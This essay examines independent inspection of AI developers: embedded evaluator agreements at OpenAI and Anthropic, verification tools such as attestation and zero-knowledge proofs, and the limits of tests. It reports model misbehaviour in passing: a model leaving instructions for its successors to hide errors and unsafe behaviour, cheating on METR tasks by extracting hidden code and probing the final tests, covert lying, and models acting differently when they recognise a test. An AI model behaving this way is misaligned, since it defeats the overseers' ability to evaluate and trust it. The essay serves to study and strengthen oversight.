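- Level one speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system and takes much of the company's information on trust. Queries and a few checkpoints chosen by the developer fit here.
- Level two requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of company-level risks. Training logs, decision records and interviews would all help, but the logs of a single training run wouldn't be enough, however detailed they were.
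- Level three takes still less for granted and covers the full range of the company's systems and processes.
- Level four rules out serious deception by the company. Continuous presence would help, but a company that controls what the inspector sees could keep some records where she never looks.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

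### Why Apollo thinks tests of the finished model come too late

Outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that this may be too late to catch scheming:

1. An inspector can detect a scheming model if it misbehaves when someone might notice, or if its reasoning reveals how it would act in other circumstances.
2. By the end of training, the model may have learned to misbehave only when it is safe to do so, and its reasoning may have become unreadable. Tests of the finished model would then find nothing.
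3. Earlier in training, the same model may have been clumsier or its reasoning clearer.
4. Inspectors should therefore examine the training run as well as the finished model.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this step but considers it likely, and thinks even a plausible chance would justify the work. If a model's scheming were undetectable from the start, examining the training run wouldn't help either.

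Some evidence suggests that training can reveal worrying behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI published findings that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. But OpenAI discovered this itself, and tests of the finished model might also have revealed it.

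Apollo plans to sell or supply this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The main difficulty, which Apollo acknowledges, is that nobody has yet caught a scheming model in ordinary use, so nobody knows which tests would work. Evaluators can't develop good methods without seeing training runs, and developers are reluctant to show them to people without proven methods. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. It also notes that inspectors can examine a training run while it is still going on, whereas testing a finished model can delay its release.

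The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. An attacker would normally use the finished model, so that is the right one to test. For other hazards, a pre-release test can come too late even if the model isn't scheming, as the Hugging Face attack by an internal model showed.

### Two arrangements at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, examine the internal system it uses to monitor its models for misbehaviour. CNA reports that they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

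On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. More is public about Apollo's terms than about the others'. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that demanding tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

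| Term | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | One from each organisation | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months |
| Scope | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Access to staff | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Public report | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | Two reports covering methods, conclusions and limitations |
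| Redaction | OpenAI can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing redactions | The researchers can't do so independently | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

If everybody works full time, Apollo will spend about 104 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with about six for the pilot. Apollo's publication terms are also much better. But the pilot had a narrower purpose. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that METR and Redwood didn't intend it to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, so the brief public summary was planned.

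The other three agreements differ in how much independence they allow. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's evaluations of alignment after training.

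Goodfire will analyse models' internal computations during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. It may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent inspection.

Apollo and METR can see more than a level-one inspector usually does. But their agreements probably don't meet level two, because they cover selected claims and training runs and leave out much of what could go wrong elsewhere in the company.

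### Redactions and unconfirmed testimony

A redaction does less harm if readers know about it. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would miss a certain kind of covert behaviour, and has five test results to support this. OpenAI asks it to remove four of them because they reveal how the monitors work. If Apollo can disclose the removal, readers know that the conclusion has more support than they can see, and can decide how far to trust Apollo about the rest. Otherwise, the conclusion appears to depend on a single test.

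Disclosure practice hasn't improved steadily. After METR evaluated GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions. In its early 2026 study of four companies, METR sent them a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval, but it says several interesting details supporting its main claims were omitted without any note to readers. The summer pilot at OpenAI was more restrictive than the GPT-5 evaluation because the researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future, and Apollo's terms suggest they were right.

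Apollo's agreement still leaves OpenAI with a lot of control. According to UA.News, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is hard to enforce because unfavourable evidence is often confidential too. For example, a log of a safeguard failing also contains details of how the safeguard works. A company could therefore cite security to hide an embarrassing result, and its request could look the same as a legitimate one.

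Someone who can read the full report is better placed to tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. Illinois's audit bill similarly lets state officials read the audit.

A more unusual rule covers interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is a reasonable protection against gossip, and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to a casual remark. But if an engineer tells Apollo that her manager ignored a warning in a meeting where nobody took notes, OpenAI can keep the story out of the report by refusing to attest to it, and readers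 would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

Common rules would make it easier to compare reports written under different contracts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out reporting principles for all kinds of evaluators, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers. An evaluator can't follow such principles if her contract forbids it, so evaluators would need to insist on them before signing.

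### How close this is to employee-level access

In September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern about a safeguard in confidence.

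Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but concludes that the company hasn't kept Altman's promise. He notes that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge.

OpenAI says the assessors get deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. It told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the list and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. These concessions are useful, and the "first phase" may be followed by others. But a lack of industry standards doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than those Altman announced.

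The critics are therefore right about the promise, but full access to Slack is a harder question than they suggest. People often express doubts in messages before anyone writes a formal document, so inspectors would want to read them. But messages also contain personnel disputes, medical absences and unrelated product plans. OpenAI could give inspectors much of what they need by opening only the channels that its safety and training teams use.

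"Employee-level" is also a vague standard, because employees such as recruiters and safety researchers can see very different things. The open letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September suggested a better standard, the access that a company's own safety staff have. An inspector could check this by asking what a named safety team can open and whether she can open it too. The letter has no legal force, but it gives evaluators a shared position to negotiate from. Without one, a developer that finds METR's conditions too demanding can look for an evaluator who asks for less.

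Anthropic made a similar promise. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company said embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. By October it had given METR this kind of access, with broader publication rights than its other evaluators had.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic came a month before OpenAI's move, although TecnoAndroid suggests that OpenAI was the first company to put the idea of embedded evaluators into practice. On the reported terms, Anthropic has come closer to giving METR employee-level access than OpenAI has with anyone. Those terms show little about how well the access works in practice, and no findings from METR's or Accenture's embedded work at Anthropic appear to have become public by early December.

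### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reason to restrict access. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is plausible because the same few organisations inspect several competitors. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Accenture is free to work for other developers.

Apollo Research divides the secrets at risk into two kinds. Some are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or the model's raw reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy. A developer can protect these by having inspectors work on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can download. Others can be explained in a sentence or two, such as an improvement to a training algorithm. Computer security can't protect these once an inspector understands them, so developers mostly rely on confidentiality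 agreements.

An inspector needs some of the short secrets to do her job. For example, she can't interpret a log of rewards without knowing how the training used them, which a competitor may also want to know. She may reveal a secret without meaning to. If she has seen one company solve a problem and then watches another struggle with it, she may find it hard to ask questions that don't hint at the solution.

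But barring inspectors from working for rivals would stop them from using what they learn at one company to spot problems at another. It would also leave each inspector dependent on one client in a market with very few.

Other fields manage similar conflicts. Apollo Research's examples are financial auditors, who see information that could move share prices, and chip factories, which make competing customers' designs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Apollo's own rules limit sensitive information to as few staff as practical and keep anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

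These precautions have drawbacks. If only one member of a team can see the key evidence, her colleagues can't check her reading of it. Studying an old training run protects current secrets but reveals less about current models. Technical methods that check a claim without revealing the underlying data could reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, but they don't yet replace a person who can look around and ask questions.

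Inspections also create a security risk. Every additional person with access to unreleased models gives thieves another account to attack, and a small nonprofit may have weaker defences than the company it inspects. OpenAI's rule that devices stay on the premises is a sensible precaution. Security seems a weaker reason for a company to choose which employees an inspector may talk to, since those employees already know whatever they would tell her. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason, but a confidentiality agreement already covers much of that.

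### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation. The reports don't identify the material or the organisation.

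Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR's team spent six days in OpenAI's offices. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

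OpenAI replied on 9 October. Its research leaders said an investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in their public letter to the company, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI has never fired anyone for doing so.

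Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company told him to keep private. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, which counts against the strongest version of that fear. The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement gives some support to his more general worry about restricted contact.

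Whichever account is correct, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni wrote in a public post, quoted by CNBC, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If OpenAI's rules were clear, remaining staff could still talk to evaluators safely by following them, but if the rules were unclear, a cautious employee's best choice is to say nothing.

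OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down in advance what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. The evaluator could keep a copy and confirm what the rules were if an employee were accused of breaking them. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Employees who answer an auditor's questions need similar protection, because they have more to lose than the auditor does.

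## Tools that verify claims without exposing secrets

Confidentiality agreements protect a developer's secrets by limiting what an inspector can see or repeat. Some newer tools would instead let her confirm a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The most useful claim to confirm is that the model she tested is the one the public uses.

She can't settle this by chatting with the public version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes how a provider could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, cutting the model's reasoning short, or compressing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) more than advertised. If the provider did this rarely, the replies alone wouldn't reveal it. Attacking the model doesn't help either, because red-teaming only tests for known threats and can't show whether a company is serving the model it promised (*Trusting What You Cannot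 See*, 2026).

### Matching the tested model to the public one

The cheapest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model produces a different string, and the weights can't practically be worked out from the string. Programmers already use fingerprints to check software downloads. An inspector could record the fingerprint of the model she tested and later ask the developer for the fingerprint of the model the public uses. But she would still have to trust the developer to calculate it from the file its servers are running.

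Special hardware can reduce the need for that trust. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a chip that even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the chip measures the code and data loaded there and signs a report of the measurements, which an outsider can check from a distance.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to connect a safety test to a public service in this way:

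1. The developer loads an encrypted model into the isolated area.
2. If the developer wants to compress the model before selling it, which would change its fingerprint, the hardware does the compression and signs a statement linking the two versions.
3. The hardware runs the inspector's test on the compressed version and signs a statement linking the model, the test and the result.
4. When a customer later uses the model, another signed statement links the reply to the model and its test result.

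The customer now has good evidence that the tested model wrote the reply, but only if the hardware is sound. Song notes that attestation relies on the chip maker's signing keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. A developer physically holds its chips, so it has more opportunity to attack them than a distant hacker does. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the checker needs an up-to-date list of what the hardware should be running. A fingerprint of the weights also does not cover a product's hidden instructions and separate filters.

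Intel and AMD sell chips with these features, and Google uses attestation in its Private AI Compute service, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Using attestation to tie a safety test to a public model is still at the prototype stage.

### Secure rooms and sealed computers

Secure rooms are the most established way to show an inspector secret material, and OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood used a version of one. Such rooms protect model weights better than they protect short secrets, which an inspector can remember.

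A sealed computer reveals less, and it can protect the inspector's secrets too. If a developer saw her biology questions, it could train the model to do well on them. In *Attestable Audits*, the model receives the questions only inside isolated hardware, which releases only a single overall result. But this means she can't follow up an odd answer. Sealed computers are therefore better for repeating a standard test on each new version, while rooms are better for investigating something unexpected.

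Brundage and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which an AI system summarises or analyses documents that are too sensitive to share directly. The inspector would then depend on that system, so she would want to know which model wrote the summary and whether the developer had given it all the documents. No proof about the model could show that the documents were complete.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

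A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. An AI provider can use one to prove that the model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain reply. The provider writes the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations and commits to the intermediate numbers, so that it can't change them later. Random challenges then combine the equations into a much smaller set of checks, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail, so no chip maker has to vouch for the result.

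On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published the prototype FlashProve, built with researchers from two universities and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing a model once takes about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a rival system that gives up secrecy but handles longer texts. The table compares the two systems.

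| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (about 32 billion parameters) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
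| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of words | No | Yes |

The computing figures have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable needs less computing than FlashProve. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, while Solberg compared Sable with his own software. He reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, a system from 2024, though newer chips may explain some of the gain. Sable doesn't hide the weights, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, he estimates. He intends it for models whose weights are already public, and for checkers, such as auditors, who can handle large proofs.

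Proving every reply would be expensive, but an inspector needs only a sample. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of replies. If she demands proofs for 300 replies chosen at random after the provider has sent them, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one that the provider can't prove. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, 300 proofs would cost about $19, while a million would cost $64,000. She should choose from ordinary customers' replies, with their permission, because a provider might recognise her own account and treat it better.

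The harder problem is that most services don't run the calculation that FlashProve and Sable prove. AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers in ways that can depend on the order of the steps, whereas both systems prove an exact version that uses whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest provider that runs its model in the usual way could therefore fail the inspector's check.

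One solution is to serve the whole-number version. Solberg finds that the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The inspector would then have to run her safety tests on the whole-number version too.

Song, an independent researcher, tries to prove the ordinary calculation instead. His system, FlashProve-Next, checks random parts of it and allows for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing on every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

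Weaker evidence can be much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. But the checker must rely on an assumption about how easily different calculations can be told apart, instead of standard cryptographic assumptions.

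If an embedded evaluator has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used to choose the words, she can rerun a sample of replies and compare them with the originals, so she may not need a proof. *DiFR* (2025) studies how to make this comparison when honest runs differ slightly. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore most useful to people the developer won't give this access, including customers and foreign governments.

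### Accounting for computing power

None of these tools would reveal a model that the developer did not disclose. An agreement between states might require them to report large training runs. An inspector would then need to know how much computing a data centre did and what it was for.

A site's total computing is the easier part to verify, because an inspector could estimate it from the number of chips and the site's electricity use. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, performs about 10^26 operations in 30 days, enough to train a model as large as the ones California's frontier law covers. But a month of answering customers might produce the same total. Small gaps in the records matter too, since an unexplained 5% of the site's work could add up to 10^26 operations in about 19 months.

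For this reason, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals aren't enough and proposes capturing evidence of individual computing jobs. Proofs about training could eventually help check that evidence, but they are at an early stage. The largest model tested in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) had 13 billion parameters, and each proof covered a challenge of only 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a full training run.

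*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways to check rules on large-scale AI and arranges them in six layers, so that one method can catch what another misses. It warns that some checks would miss AI that isn't public, such as a disinformation operation or dangerous research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal tools aren't feasible yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. These inspections need little new technology, but they require a state to let a rival into some of its most valuable buildings, and they are still only a proposal for AI.

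### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement in force appears to require a state to admit another state's inspectors to its AI data centres. The most prominent talks, between the United States and China, have produced much less than that.

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits but doesn't mention inspection. Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

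The November talks went slightly further. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said beforehand that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement describes a way for one country to check what the other does. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

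The incident channel might still create some work for inspectors inside each country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Someone would have to establish what had happened, and a government might not want to rely on the company's account. But a firm that built tools for inspecting foreign data centres would have no customer yet.

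### Who would buy a tool that no rule requires

Sceptics think nobody will pay for verification until a law or treaty requires it. FlashProve fits this view. Its code is public, but Ticong notes that Anthropic labels it an unmaintained research artefact, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. None of the laws described earlier requires this kind of proof.

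Developers have their own reason to buy some of the technology, because hardware that hides a model from an inspector also hides it from thieves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents isolated hardware as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data. Anthropic also suggests that FlashProve could expose a hacked server, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Businesses that buy AI through an intermediary may want to check that they are getting the model they pay for. Attestable, a start-up that sells zero-knowledge proofs, announced $20 million of seed funding in August, so some investors evidently expect it to find customers. Infobae adds that it hasn't published its code, which makes its performance claims hard to check.

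Regulators could plausibly become customers later. A rule that companies may serve only approved models is hard to enforce if a company can change its model after approval, and Anthropic lists support for such rules among FlashProve's uses. But a legislature can't sensibly require a tool that doesn't exist yet. Such a law would need an exception like the one in the EU's code of practice for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator, and every developer could use it.

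The reply is strongest for treaties, since neither government is likely to accept limits on its own AI if it can't check the other's. It is weaker within a single country, where a law could already require a developer to record the fingerprint of every version it releases and every version an inspector tests, and to let the inspector compare the fingerprints on site. That would cost very little, and later rules could add attestation or proofs as they became practical.

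Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research and early trials of the more demanding kinds of audit. Part of that money should go to maintaining the verification tools. A prototype can persuade legislators that a rule is feasible, but regulators can't rely on software that nobody updates.

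## How much the tests can show

Proof that customers are using the tested model is useful only if the test was good. In late 2026, inspectors usually couldn't run enough tests to rule out rare failures, and they had few tasks hard enough for the best models. Some widely used tests had many mistakes, and models often detected that they were being tested. Inspectors can work around much of this if they only want to find faults, but not if they want to certify that a model is safe.

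### Clean runs and rare failures

If an agent has a failure rate of p, the chance that it never misbehaves in n runs is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an inspector who sees no failures in n runs can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Even if the model in the earlier biology example had refused all 1,000 of the tester's requests, it might still answer three dangerous requests in every thousand. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Even one failure in 10,000 could mean many failures in heavy use, as with Mythos 5.1's rare workarounds.

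The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. An inspector who writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 100 times has 30,000 runs. But if the model nearly always reacts to a given scenario the same way, she has learned about as much as she would from 300 runs, and the upper bound is 1%.

An outside inspector would struggle to collect as many realistic test tasks as a developer can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

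Running a test more times doesn't reveal failures in situations the test leaves out. Suppose 1% of an agent's work is a kind the inspector never thought to test, and the agent fails at a tenth of it. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the limit she certified, and she could run her test a million times without finding out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results to settings other than the ones tested. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

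### When the tasks are too short

A test can also be too easy to measure the best models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model completed all five, METR could be 95% confident only that its success rate on such tasks was above about 55%.

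With so few long tasks, small decisions about scoring can change the result enormously. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

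| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discarded those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. There is a case for each method, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task but may well be able to. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the choice of method would decide whether the model needed them.

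METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it meant that an independent inspection relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

### Mistakes in the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of coding problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and used it both to track dangerous capabilities and to advertise new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that other developers switch to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. By July, the company had withdrawn that recommendation.

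OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them (27.4% of all 731) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true figure could be higher.

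Some tasks were unfair to the model because their tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, or because the instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Others were too lenient, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, which leaves about a quarter of the set unfair in other ways. The best score had reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of these unfair tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or memorised the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

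FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had even more errors. Its publisher, Epoch AI, had mathematicians review every problem, and a second review of a random sample suggested that about one in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI had completed the first 300 problems in February 2025, systems-analysis.ru reports, so developers had been quoting scores on a faulty test for more than a year.

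Epoch deserves credit for publishing the errors in its FrontierMath test, and AI tools now make such errors much easier to find. Correcting the test raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so a faulty test may still show which of two models is better.

Safety decisions often depend on the score itself. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a biology test, but the test's answer key is wrong for 30% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly would score 70%, so it would not trigger the safeguards.

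Inspectors' own tests may contain just as many errors, and fewer people can spot them. An inspector who keeps her questions secret so that developers can't train on them needs someone else to check the questions, but a client who wants a quick report has little reason to pay for that check.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives the same final figure but attributes a starting figure of 1–2% to a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the final figure is more certain than the size of the rise.

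The same study found that models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions such as lying became more common when the researchers removed remarks about tests from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. The study's main success was special training that reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training also made models mention tests more explicitly, so some of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

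Newer models appear to be better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. The models' scores for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat its predecessors. However, the ranking of models could change depending on which AI system had produced the real-use records. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

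Anthropic has examined its models' internal computations for unprompted awareness of being tested. A model judging the records of Anthropic's safety audits found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum writer cheema (2026), points out that Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

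That criticism is important because the effect seems to vary a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), another forum writer, peralice, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

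Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

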